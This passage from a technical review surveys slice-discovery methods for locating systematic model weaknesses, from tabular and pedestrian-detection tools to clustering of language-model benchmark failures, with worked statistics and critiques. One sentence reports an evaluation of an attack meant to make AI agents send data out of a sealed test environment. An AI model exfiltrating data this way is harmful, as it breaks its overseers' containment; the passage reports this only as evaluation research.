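where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If the average losses differ by 0.2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the effect size is 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size, mainly because the comparison groups differ. Everyone outside the group "men" is a woman, and women's loss is only 0.22. People outside the professions have a loss of about 0.33.

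The search goes from general groups to specific ones.

1. Divide numeric columns into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29.
2. Examine every group defined by a single value, such as "married".
3. Keep a group if its effect size reaches a threshold and its loss is significantly higher than everyone else's.
4. Add another value to each group that did not qualify, and repeat until there are as many groups as the user asked for.

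On the census data, Slice Finder returned married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463, 0.52), wives (1,406, 0.46), and people with capital gains of exactly $3,103 (94, 0.87) or $4,386 (67, 0.94). Checking whether a new person belongs to any of these groups is easy. However, husbands and wives make up nearly all the married people, so three of the five groups reflect the same weakness. A developer may not be able to fix it, because married people's incomes may be harder to predict from the columns.

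Chung and colleagues tested whether the search recovers known weaknesses by picking groups at random and flipping half the labels in each. Slice Finder recovered these groups much more accurately than k-means did, and the k-means clusters had an average effect size of about zero. However, k-means ignored the model's errors, so this result is weak evidence against methods like Domino that use those errors.

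### False alarms from testing many groups

Suppose a search tests 1,000 groups on which the model does no worse than elsewhere. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags such a group 5% of the time, so the search will flag about 50 of them. If the data also contains 20 real weaknesses and the search finds them all, about 50 of the roughly 70 groups it reports are false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups, each has to pass at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but real weaknesses in small groups will often fail such a strict test. The correction also requires the number of tests to be known in advance. In Slice Finder it isn't, because users can change the effect-size threshold and continue the search.

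Slice Finder instead uses a procedure called alpha-investing, which treats the 5% as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and a group that passes restores some. Slice Finder tests broad, large groups first because they are more likely to pass. It stakes the whole budget on each test, so one failure can use it up, and the order of the tests matters a great deal. The procedure keeps the expected number of false alarms at or below 5% of the expected number of reported groups. If searches report 20 groups on average, at most one should be false on average.

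This limits how many groups are false alarms, but the search can still overestimate how severe a real weakness is. A developer needs new data to measure its severity.

Chung and colleagues left out the significance test when they produced the five census groups. The two capital-gains groups would almost certainly have passed it, since their effect sizes put them more than five standard errors above everyone else. In the same experiment, a decision-tree version of the tool returned a group of seven people with an effect size of 0.58, which probably would not have passed.

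### SliceLine: scoring and pruning

Slice Finder doesn't subdivide a group once it has kept it. If the income model were worst on married people with doctorates, a user would see only "married people". Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this can hide the groups with the largest errors. Their method ranks all groups by a single score:

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right).$$

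Here $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the group, $\bar e$ is the average error overall, $|S|$ is the size of the group and $n$ is the size of the dataset. $\alpha$ determines how much average error counts relative to size. The whole dataset scores 0, and a group needs a positive score to appear in the results.

The model that gets 500 of 10,000 photos wrong, including 80 of the 200 snow photos, has an error rate on snow eight times its average. The dataset is 50 times the size of the snow group. With $\alpha = 0.95$, which Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, the score is 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 49 = 4.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is −21, and the search would not report snow.

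SliceLine can skip many combinations without examining their data. Suppose 1,000 of the photos show night scenes, and the model gets 60 of those wrong. The group "snow at night" lies inside both the snow group and the night group, so it has at most 200 photos and at most 60 errors. SliceLine also requires a group to contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 inputs, which here means at least 100 photos. The highest possible score for "snow at night" is therefore 5.5, for 60 errors among 100 photos. If the search already has enough groups with higher scores, it can skip "snow at night" and every narrower group inside it.

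Even with this shortcut, SliceLine is certain to find the highest-scoring groups among the combinations it covers. On the census data, it searched combinations of up to three values in 5.6 seconds. Chung and colleagues had reported more than 100 seconds for Slice Finder, though on a different version of the problem. When many columns are correlated, groups stay large even when several values are combined, so pruning helps less. For this reason, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four values on three of their datasets.

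SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false alarms unlikely because groups must be large and people inspect the few top-ranked ones. This seems right for the 10,000 photos. With $\alpha = 0.95$, a group of 100 photos needs at least 32 errors for a positive score, which would almost never happen by chance at an average error rate of 5%. False alarms are much more likely in a small dataset. With 400 photos and the same error rate, a group of 32 needs only three errors, and about 21% of harmless groups of that size would have at least that many.

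### Pedestrian attributes from the operational design domain

A street photo has no columns to search, so Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) create them in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They base the attributes on the operational design domain, which for a car includes the kinds of road user it has to recognise. Safety experts use this description to argue that the test data covers the situations the car will meet, so they can use a weakness expressed in the same terms directly in that argument. Developers can also see from it which photos to collect.

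For pedestrians, the attributes are gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, occlusion (whether something partly hides the person) and size. For railway photos, they also include whether the person is a construction worker. The method has four steps.

1. Cut each pedestrian out of the street photos and discard the smallest ones.
2. Have CLIP choose between the possible values of each attribute, such as "young" and "adult". Size and, in one dataset, occlusion come from existing annotations.
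3. Check 60 of the cut-outs by hand for each value, to estimate how often CLIP is right.
4. Run SliceLine on single attributes and pairs, once with the observed error rates and once with corrected ones, and merge the two lists.

Gannamaneni and colleagues exclude pedestrians who appear small in the image because neither CLIP nor people can label them reliably, and because size affects performance so strongly that it would dominate the results. The search therefore provides no information about distant pedestrians.

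### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose the tested model misses 40% of young pedestrians and 10% of adults. CLIP sorts the pedestrians into the two groups, but only 70% of those it labels "young" are young, and 95% of those it labels "adult" are adults. The observed error rate for the "young" label is

$$0.70 \times 40\% + 0.30 \times 10\% = 31\%,$$

and for the "adult" label it is

$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 11.5\%.$$

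Wrong labels mix the two groups, which makes the weakness look smaller. A tester knows the observed rates and can estimate how accurate the labels are, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. Let $a$ be the observed error rate for the "young" label, $b$ the rate for the "adult" label, and $p$ and $q$ the shares of those labels that are correct. The true error rate for young pedestrians is

$$\frac{q\,a - (1-p)\,b}{p + q - 1} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.31 - 0.30 \times 0.115}{0.65} = 0.40.$$

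The true gap between the groups equals the observed gap divided by $p + q - 1$, so if the denominator is 0.65, an observed gap of 19.5 points means a true gap of 30. The denominator is smaller when the labels are less reliable. If $p + q$ is 1, both labels contain the same mix of people, and the true gap can't be calculated. The method therefore discards an attribute when the denominator is close to zero.

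Checking 60 cut-outs by hand leaves some uncertainty in $p$. A typical sampling error would change the estimate from 0.70 to 0.64 or 0.76, and the corrected rate would then be 43% or 38%.

### When CLIP and the model fail on the same people

The formula assumes that label errors and model errors are independent. For example, it assumes that the detector misses young pedestrians equally often whether CLIP labels them correctly or not. Heavy occlusion can violate this assumption, because a parked car that hides most of a child makes the child harder for both CLIP and the detector to recognise.

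Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 pedestrians "young", 700 of them correctly. It labels another 2,800 "adult", but 140 of these are children, nearly all of them behind cars. The detector misses 90% of those 140 and 30% of the other 700, so its error rate on all children is still 40%. The observed rates are now 24% for "young" and 14% for "adult", and the formula gives 29%. This is slightly closer to 40% than the observed 24%, but still well below it, because the children the detector misses most often are labeled "adult".

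A shared cause can also make the formula show a weakness that doesn't exist. Suppose the detector misses 10% of children and 10% of most adults, but half of the 300 partly hidden adults whom CLIP labels "young". The observed miss rates are 22% for people labeled "young" and 10% for everyone else, and the formula gives 27.5% for children. The tester would report children as a serious weakness and collect photos of them, when the problem is occlusion.

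Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the independence assumption did not always hold. They derived an exact formula with extra terms for the shared errors, but using it requires measuring how often the model fails on correctly and wrongly labelled members of each group. Doing this for every combination of attributes would take too much work, so their method leaves the terms out.

### Results on synthetic data and celebrity photos

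To test the correction, Gannamaneni and colleagues created a table of 200,000 rows with nine yes-or-no attributes and a noisy copy of each attribute. About 30 of the 162 possible groups with one or two attributes were weak. With good labels, even the uncorrected search found essentially the same weak groups as a search with perfect labels. With poor labels, the uncorrected search found only a few, while the merged list included most of them and some false alarms. The label errors were apparently random, so the experiment doesn't test the correction when label errors and model errors share a cause.

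CelebA provides a more realistic test because it records the true attributes. A general-purpose image classifier had to recognise each celebrity as a person. It was right 94.4% of the time, but it often classified people in hats as objects. The top seven groups in the merged list included the six on which the classifier did worst according to the true attributes.

| Group | True error | Observed with CLIP's labels | Corrected |
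|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 69% | 38% | 61% |
| Hat, no beard | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 50% | 34% | 54% |
| Hat, no goatee | 46% | 33% | 53% |
| Hat, no glasses | 45% | 33% | 54% |
| Hat, not smiling | 45% | 36% | 60% |
| Hat, not bald | 44% | 32% | 51% |

The observed rates were too low for all seven groups, by 16 points on average. The corrected rates were off by about 10 points, and were usually too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overstating a weakness is safer than understating it. That is reasonable for finding problems, but not for deciding whether a model meets a fixed error limit. All seven groups are also variations on people in hats, which makes the list repetitive.

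### Weaknesses in pedestrian models

The researchers then tested two public models, a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100k street photos and a SETR segmentation model on Cityscapes. They also tested a third model, from an industrial partner, on railway photos from RailSem19. A model counted as failing when its box or outline overlapped too little with the pedestrian. The table shows each model's weakest single attribute, with observed rates calculated approximately from the published figures.

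| Photos | Overall error | Weakest attribute | Observed error | Corrected error | $p + q - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 5.7% | not blurry | about 7% | 12.6% | 0.19 |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | dark skin | about 4% | 5.9% | 0.50 |
| RailSem19 | 64.4% | young | about 70% | 86.6% | 0.39 |

The BDD100k result is doubtful. It would be strange for a detector to miss sharp pedestrians more often than blurry ones, and CLIP's "not blurry" label was correct only 48% of the time. The correction multiplies the observed gap by about five, turning a difference of roughly two points into eleven points. All five top groups for this detector include "not blurry". The worst, "not blurry and occluded", has a corrected error rate of 22.1%.

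The Cityscapes weakness has better support because the observed error rate was already about three times as high for pedestrians labelled dark-skinned as for the rest, but only 55% of those labels were correct. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that many Cityscapes scenes are grey, and poor light could lead CLIP to label a person dark-skinned and also make the person harder to detect. Someone would need to label skin colour and lighting by hand to separate their effects.

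For young, dark-skinned people in the railway photos, the paper reports a corrected error rate of 100%. But the reported gap from the average implies that the formula returned an impossible rate of about 110% and that the researchers capped it. Either the estimates of label accuracy were off or the independence assumption failed. The figure can't be taken literally, though the model may still perform poorly on young people.

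### Does the named attribute cause the failures?

Even when the labels are correct, an attribute linked to failures may not cause them. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) tested this with simulated street scenes in which pedestrians came from a fixed set of 3D figures. They scored a segmentation model from 0 to 1 by how well its outlines overlapped the true ones. The model scored lowest on two figures, numbers 9 and 23.

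The researchers paired pedestrians that used a low-scoring figure with those that used a high-scoring figure and were most similar in distance, visibility, size and position. Pairing reduced the gap between figure 9 and figure 4, one of the highest-scoring, from 0.163 to 0.009. Figure 9 had therefore mostly appeared in harder situations, and more training images of it would probably not have helped. For figure 23, the gap from figure 4 grew from 0.183 to 0.222, which makes the figure itself a likely cause. Pairing can rule out only recorded causes, and a simulator records far more than a street camera does.

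### HiBug2: attributes proposed by a language model

An expert may not think of every attribute that matters. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose attributes. GPT compares pairs of images from the dataset and lists the differences. It also suggests what could make the task difficult, such as features that make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image. GPT then assigns every image a value for each attribute.

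HiBug2's search is similar to SliceLine's. It drops groups with fewer than ten images and builds larger combinations only from the groups that remain. For combinations of four attributes, this was 510 times as fast as trying them all. HiBug2 then removes any combination on which the model does better than on a broader group that contains it.

An expert might have missed some of its findings. The image model BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the photo showed something man-made, such as a zoo fence. Chen and colleagues also compared the worst 10% of groups across models. The overlap averaged 86% for four object detectors but was only 31% for three bear classifiers. They suggest that the detectors all struggle with the same difficulties in the task, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. Named groups make this comparison easy because they stay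 the same when the model changes.

HiBug2 also suggests weak groups that may be missing from the test data, either by replacing one value in a known weak group with a similar one or by asking GPT. Performance on the suggested groups was 7.6% to 64.6% below average, depending on the task and approach.

The main difficulty is the number of results. Chen and colleagues counted every combination of three attributes on which performance was at least 0.2 below average. They found 1,086 for a classifier that distinguishes five kinds of bear, and 11,357 for the smallest of four models that estimate body pose. Many of these groups reflect the same weakness. For example, retraining the bear classifier on white, sitting teddy bears also improved its accuracy on groups that shared one of those attributes.

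Other groups are probably false alarms, since Chen and colleagues don't describe a significance test. If a classifier is 78% accurate on every kind of image, a group of ten will have five or more errors about 5% of the time, which is enough to count as weak. They expect GPT's occasional labelling errors to make little difference. But if each of three labels is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right for only 73% of images. In the pedestrian example, a similar figure, 70%, reduced the observed error rate from 40% to 31%.

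HiBug2 also never beat Domino on precision-at-10 in Konforti and colleagues' tests.

### Named attributes or learned clusters

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the top slices from Domino and Spotlight with the five worst attribute groups in the celebrity photos. They measured overlap as the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either. The overlap was between 0.13 and 0.24 for Domino and about 0.32 for Spotlight. Domino's slice contained 64% of all the model's failures, but a developer could do little with one of its suggested descriptions, "a photo of the vocalist person".

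The comparison favours named attributes because it treats the groups they define as the right answer. A clustering method that found a different weakness would get no credit. Another method identified the main problem without an attribute list. It trains a linear classifier to separate failures from successes in CLIP's embedding space, and the description it produced for its slice was "a photo of a person wearing a hat".

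Named attributes make it easier for a tester to decide whether a new input belongs to a slice because, unlike Domino's clusters, they don't depend on the model's prediction. But the decision can be wrong if the labels are wrong. For pedestrians, the share of correct labels ranged from 42% for "young" in the railway photos to 99% for "white" skin in BDD100k, so a tester may have to check membership by hand.

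As with tables, the search can't find a weakness that depends on an attribute missing from the list. If snow isn't listed, for example, errors on snow photos might turn up only under a correlated attribute such as clothing colour. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that lists based on the operational design domain are incomplete. They study only missed pedestrians, because a list for false detections would have to describe almost everything else that can appear in a street.

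Attribute lists can also miss relations between objects. A list may include "partly hidden" but not what hides the object, and adding every possible obstruction quickly increases the number of combinations. *GH-ESD* therefore generates whole phrases, which can specify that a person or a car is in the way. Its precision-at-10 for object detectors was 0.10 higher than that of the best earlier method, in a comparison that included HiBug2 with a newer GPT model.

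Clustering can help extend a list of attributes. For example, after Yu and colleagues' method found the women in vintage-looking photos, a tester could add "vintage-looking" as an attribute, label every photo for it, and measure the error rate on the complete slice.

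## Language models: grouping failures on benchmark questions

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so software can find its errors by comparing each prediction with the correct label. A language model answers in free text, and someone has to decide whether the answer is right. A grading mistake can look like a weakness in the model. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) describe a question about the actor who played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future*. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark marked this wrong because its reference answer was "Michael Andrew Fox".

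Developers often use a second language model as the judge, which is risky if the judge can't check what happened. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested three models with an attack meant to make an AI agent send data out of a sealed test environment. The judge marked the attack as successful in 73% to 100% of the runs, depending on the model, but the agents had only described the malicious script or written it out, and never made a network call.

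The inputs in a failing group can share a topic (such as organic chemistry), a skill (such as trigonometry), or a faulty step that appears in unrelated tasks. In one of Yuan and Qian's examples, an agent that had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on Spotify missed one because it looked only at the first page of results. For the same reason, it accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo. Clustering the tasks by their text would probably separate these two failures, since one task is about music and the other is about money.

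There may also be no fixed test set, because users can type anything. Some methods therefore write new questions as they search.

### DEIM and Edisa: text classifiers

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEIM, which seems to be the first systematic benchmark of slice discovery for text. It covers classifiers with fixed labels, such as "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", so it needs no judge.

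The same paper introduced Edisa. Like Domino, Edisa fits a Gaussian mixture to embeddings and predictions, but where Domino also uses the correct label, Edisa uses the gap between that label and the predicted probabilities. If a sentence is grammatical and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.3, the gap is 0.7. After fitting the mixture on labelled sentences, Edisa can assign unlabelled ones to groups by summing over the possible labels.

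Hua and colleagues used this to flag sentences that a classifier would probably get wrong. The table shows the share of flagged sentences that the classifier got wrong, averaged over nine datasets.

| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

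Flagging the least confident predictions did about as well as Domino, or better. For BERT, most of Edisa's lead over this baseline came from three datasets of online comments about gender, race and religion, where the lead averaged 26 points, compared with 5 on the other six datasets.

DEIM also tests whether a method can recover errors that share a known feature, such as negation. Edisa recovered 59% of them and Domino recovered 54%, both with a precision of 19%. These figures are hard to interpret because Hua and colleagues seem to describe each test set as half such errors and half random sentences. If so, a random selection would have a precision of at least 50%. Either the mix was different or they calculated precision in another way.

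### ProbeLLM: searching for new failures

Edisa needs a probability for each possible label, which open-ended answers don't have. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's answers and generates the test questions during the search.

1. ProbeLLM runs the model on questions from an existing benchmark until it has a few failures to start from.
2. It chooses between two kinds of search. A broad search looks for topics unlike those already covered, and a local search makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name.
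3. It picks an earlier question to build on, and a language model writes a new one. That model can run Python code and search the web to work out the reference answer.
4. The tested model answers, and a judge (GPT-5.2) compares its answer with the reference.
5. After 100 new questions per benchmark, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure. ProbeLLM embeds each question together with this description and clusters the results with HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that can find clusters of different densities.
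6. A language model names each cluster. It sees a few typical failures, plus some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with a similar question that the model got right.

In step 3, ProbeLLM picks the question $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{E_v}{N_v} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}},$$

where $N_v$ is the number of new questions already built on $v$, $E_v$ is how many of those the model failed, and $N_u$ is the number built on the question from which $v$ came. The first term favours questions that have led to many failures, and the second favours those that the search has barely tried. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $N_u = 12$. A question that led to six failures in ten attempts scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. One that led to one failure in two attempts scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search tries it next.

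Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, starting from five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models failed 31% to 90% of the new questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The search deliberately returns to places where the model fails, so these rates measure how well it finds failures, not how often the model would fail on ordinary questions of the same kind.

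Five people checked a sample of the questions. They agreed with all of the judge's decisions, which suggests that a judge with a reference answer is much more reliable than one without. However, they considered only 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If that share held for all 500 questions, about 32 would have a wrong reference answer. This is a bigger problem for better models, because they fail fewer questions. Wrong references could account for at most 8% of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed about 400 questions, and at most 17% for GPT-oss-20b, which failed about 185.

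### Do weaker models have more kinds of failure?

Across the 12 models, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.864 with the average error rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates tend to fail in more diverse ways, and that the number of clusters reflects this diversity rather than an artefact of the method.

A simpler explanation is that every model answered the same number of questions, so weaker models produced more failures to cluster. The table shows approximate failure counts, calculated from the published error rates. The first four models answered 500 questions each, and Gemini answered 400 in each of its two runs.

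| Tested model | Model that wrote the questions | Error rate | Failures | Clusters | Failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-5.2 | 42% | 209 | 10 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.2 | 59% | 293 | 11 | 27 |
| Ministral 14B | GPT-5.2 | 65% | 325 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | 80% | 400 | 19 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 124 | 6 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 224 | 11 | 20 |

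Llama had almost twice as many failures as DeepSeek and almost twice as many clusters. The two Gemini rows are more informative because they test the same model. When a different model wrote the questions, Gemini's failures and clusters both nearly doubled, although its weaknesses had not changed. The number of clusters didn't always rise with the number of failures. GPT-5.2 had ten clusters in both versions of this experiment, although its error rate rose from 32% to 46%.

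Extra failures don't have to create extra clusters, which supports Huang and colleagues' reading. If a model had only ten kinds of weakness, extra failures could make those ten clusters larger. Llama's failures on the original benchmark questions formed only four clusters, averaging 60 members. But ProbeLLM's search probably prevents clusters from growing this way. The local search tries close variants of a failing question, and the broad search then moves to another topic, so each failure can grow into its own small cluster. The average cluster had between 10.6 and 13.6 members for all four models in the upper part of the table.

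The correlation is therefore weak evidence about diversity. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each model, say 150, before clustering them.

### FailureScope: grouping questions by which models fail

*FailureScope* groups questions mainly by which models get them wrong. Saban started with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four commercial models failed. Each task has a text embedding and a list of 18 pass-or-fail results, one per model. Saban scaled both to the same length, then multiplied the embedding by 0.1 and the results by 0.9. In squared distance, a difference in the results therefore counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in the embedding.

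After compressing these lists with UMAP, HDBSCAN found 25 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.119. The silhouette of one task is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are well separated, and a score near 0 means that the task lies on a border. At 0.119, a typical task is only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the next one.

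The number of clusters is also uncertain. A rerun found 23, while a check with the same minimum cluster size found 9, or 10 if the largest cluster is split in two, as Saban did.

The largest cluster held 278 tasks, or 22% of the total. Splitting it didn't make it much more coherent. For an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model checked whether ten tasks from each cluster fitted the cluster's label. It classified 93% of the sampled tasks from the arithmetic clusters as fitting, but only 30% of those from the parts of the large cluster and 55% overall.

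Twelve of the models had no pass-or-fail results for most of the tasks, so Saban filled in 55.2% of all the entries with each model's average. Filling them with zeros instead raised the silhouette to 0.774 and left only 10 clusters. The measured separation therefore depends heavily on the filled-in values.

The scoring also looks doubtful. All four commercial models failed the same 836 tasks, and 809 of these came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Such models normally do well on both. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model from 2023, failed 52% of those for which it had results. A fault in how the software posed or scored the questions seems more likely than a real weakness in the models.

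These problems may explain why some clusters mix benchmarks. Saban interprets a cluster of MMLU and MBPP tasks as a shared pattern of failure. But if every commercial model fails two tasks and the other twelve models have no results for either, the tasks will have identical lists of results even if they require different skills.

### What a significant but weak clustering supports

Saban defends the low silhouette with a permutation test. The test keeps each task in its cluster but shuffles each model's results among the tasks. Shuffling preserves each model's pass rate but removes any tendency for models to fail on the same tasks. The silhouette in this analysis was 0.140 with the real results and averaged −0.085 over 1,000 shuffles, none of which reached 0.140.

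This test is too easy to pass, because HDBSCAN had fitted the clusters to the real results. Suppose Saban had tossed 18 coins for each task and clustered the tasks by their tosses. The clusters would fit those tosses better than they fit shuffled tosses, so the test could give a significant result even though there was nothing to find. A fair test would cluster the data again after each shuffle. Saban thought this would take too much computation for 1,000 shuffles, but 19 shuffles would have been enough for a test at the 5% level.

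Even a fair significance test could not show that the clusters are different kinds of failure. Suppose that tasks differ only in difficulty, and that stronger models solve everything weaker ones solve and more. Models would then fail on the same tasks far more often than chance would predict, so the test would give a significant result. But the tasks would lie along a line from easy to hard, and any division of that line into 25 groups would be arbitrary. A significant result therefore supports the claim that failures are related across models, but showing 25 distinct weaknesses would require a much higher silhouette and less missing data.

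Weak clusters can still help a tester choose questions. Saban rebuilt the clusters without one model's results, then used a small sample of questions to estimate which clusters that model did worst on. With 50 questions spread across the clusters, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for questions spread across the benchmarks and 0.34 for random questions. With 100 questions, spreading them across the benchmarks worked slightly better than spreading them across the clusters. The comparison also favours sampling by cluster, because the goal is to rank those same clusters.

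Deciding whether a new question belongs to one of these clusters takes a lot of compute, because someone has to run the question on all the models first.

### EvalTree: checking weak skills on new questions

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups questions by the skill they require, without using the tested model's answers. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing that skill, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". EvalTree embeds these phrases and divides them with k-means, then divides each group again, to build a tree from broad skills to specific ones. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it.

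EvalTree then calculates the tested model's accuracy for every group. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% accurate on trigonometry. The groups include questions the model answered correctly as well as those it got wrong, which avoids the selection effect of clustering only errors.

Chance can still make a group look weak. EvalTree reports a group if the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold the user chooses, and if the same is true of every subgroup directly below it in the tree that has at least 20 questions. With a threshold of 50%, a group of 20 questions qualifies if the model gets five or fewer right. A group of five qualifies if the model gets them all wrong, which would happen about 3% of the time if the model's true accuracy were 50%. Zeng and colleagues don't correct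 for testing many groups, and suggest that users choose a stricter threshold instead.

They checked the weaknesses on new questions. They built the tree from 4,000 MATH problems, then placed the other 1,000 in it by writing a skill phrase for each and following the nearest cluster centre at each branch. Accuracy on the new problems in weak groups was generally below the threshold, as it had been on the original ones. They got similar results on three other benchmarks, and when they tested weaknesses found on MATH on a separate set of college problems. The weaknesses therefore held on average, but these checks combined the questions from all the weak groups, so some individual weaknesses may not have held.

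Zeng and colleagues also compared EvalTree with two methods that ask a language model to list weaknesses or skills directly. On artificial test results with ten known weaknesses, EvalTree usually identified the weaknesses more accurately than the other two did. Training a model on questions generated for the weak skills EvalTree found on MATH raised its accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on questions about mathematics in general. The gain is in overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the weak skills themselves improved.

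One apparent weakness was a fault in the evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a skill that EvalTree named "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". Many of the questions in this group were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer answers that complied over refusals. This isn't clear from the group's name, so a developer has to read the questions too.

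EvalTree's groups are promising for the kind of retesting that *CASPER* describes, because a question's group doesn't depend on the model being tested. A tester would need to save the tree, the prompt, and the versions of the language model and embedding model. Each new question also needs a solution before EvalTree can assign it to a group.

### Can a language model explain a failure?

Five annotators rated ProbeLLM's cluster descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But they judged only whether a description fitted the failures they were shown, and in the user study with COCO photos, descriptions that fitted well were no more likely to be correct.

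A stronger check is to change the questions. In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones and suggests conditions that cause failure, such as a variable that a program updates on every pass through a loop. It then adds these conditions to questions the tested model got right and removes them from questions it got wrong. The effect of a condition is the average drop in accuracy when it is added to each possible combination of the others. Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither of two conditions, 60% with the first, 80% with the second and 40% with both. Adding the first condition lowers accuracy by 30 points without the second and by 40 points with it, so its effect is the average, 35 points.

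The largest effects ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 across six groups of mathematics, logic and programming questions. Adding a condition can also make a question longer or harder in other ways, so part of the drop may have a different cause. When Yang repeated the procedure on smaller samples, the lists of conditions overlapped fairly well, with an average overlap of at least 0.59. (Two lists of five that share four conditions have an overlap of 0.67.) The order of importance was much less stable, with average correlations between repetitions ranging from 0 to 0.71, so the top condition may not be the main problem.

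The tested model's own reasoning is a less reliable guide. Yang had GPT-4o mini write out its steps without any results, then gave only those steps to a second program, which carried them out. The table shows how often the steps failed to reproduce the model's answer when that answer was correct, for four prompting methods.

| Questions | Correct answers that the steps did not reproduce |
|---|---|
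| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.6–2.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 3.3–6.4% |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 2.3–10.7% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 4.2–54.3% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 57.8–70.0% |

The prompt alone accounted for the difference between 4% and 54% on the puzzles. The HotpotQA figures probably overstate the problem, because the second program had no access to the facts it needed. The low figures for mathematics show that the steps are enough to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it in some other way.

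Yuan and Qian use their method to write new questions for improving prompts and for training, but the questions could also test where a description applies. For the Michael J. Fox failure, a language model blamed the program for not giving the name in its standard form. The method then wrote a question asking for another actor's full name and one asking for the name Fox uses professionally. If the program answers both correctly, it can supply whichever form a question requests. The original question didn't ask for a full name, so the developer should correct the reference answer instead of the program.

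## Reusing slices as regression tests after a model changes

A developer who has repaired a weakness will want to know whether it comes back in later versions. Suppose a pedestrian detector often misses people holding umbrellas. To turn this slice into a regression class, a tester needs:

1. a membership rule that doesn't depend on the model under test, such as "the person is holding an open umbrella"
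2. the umbrella photos that the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong (the complete slice)
3. the old model's error rate on photos that played no part in discovering the slice
4. enough photos to detect a change that would matter
5. a pass criterion, chosen before anyone runs the new version.

A tester who doesn't use fresh photos can mistake chance for improvement. If the slice's error rate was 40% in the discovery data but its true rate is 30%, a new model that is no better than the old one will seem to have improved by ten percentage points.

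### Why a cluster loses its meaning after retraining

GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot normally define a slice by its position in the model's last hidden layer, but the meaning of the numbers in that layer can change when the model is retrained. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, and umbrella photos lie near (3, 0). A network retrained from a different random start may put them near (0, 3) and adjust its final step so that every prediction stays the same. The region around (3, 0) would then hold other photos, or none. A successful repair can also break up the cluster, because the network learns to separate photos that it used to confuse.

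A tester can keep a copy of the old network and use it only to assign photos to clusters. This keeps cluster membership the same when the model changes, but each cluster still contains photos that the old network treated as similar, and what they have in common may be hard to name. With Domino, using the old model's predictions would also keep favouring photos that the old model got wrong, so the new model would look better than it is.

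Rules based on named attributes, such as "male pedestrians who are more than 90% hidden" from Gannamaneni and colleagues, avoid these problems if the labels are correct.

### Counting the inputs that changed

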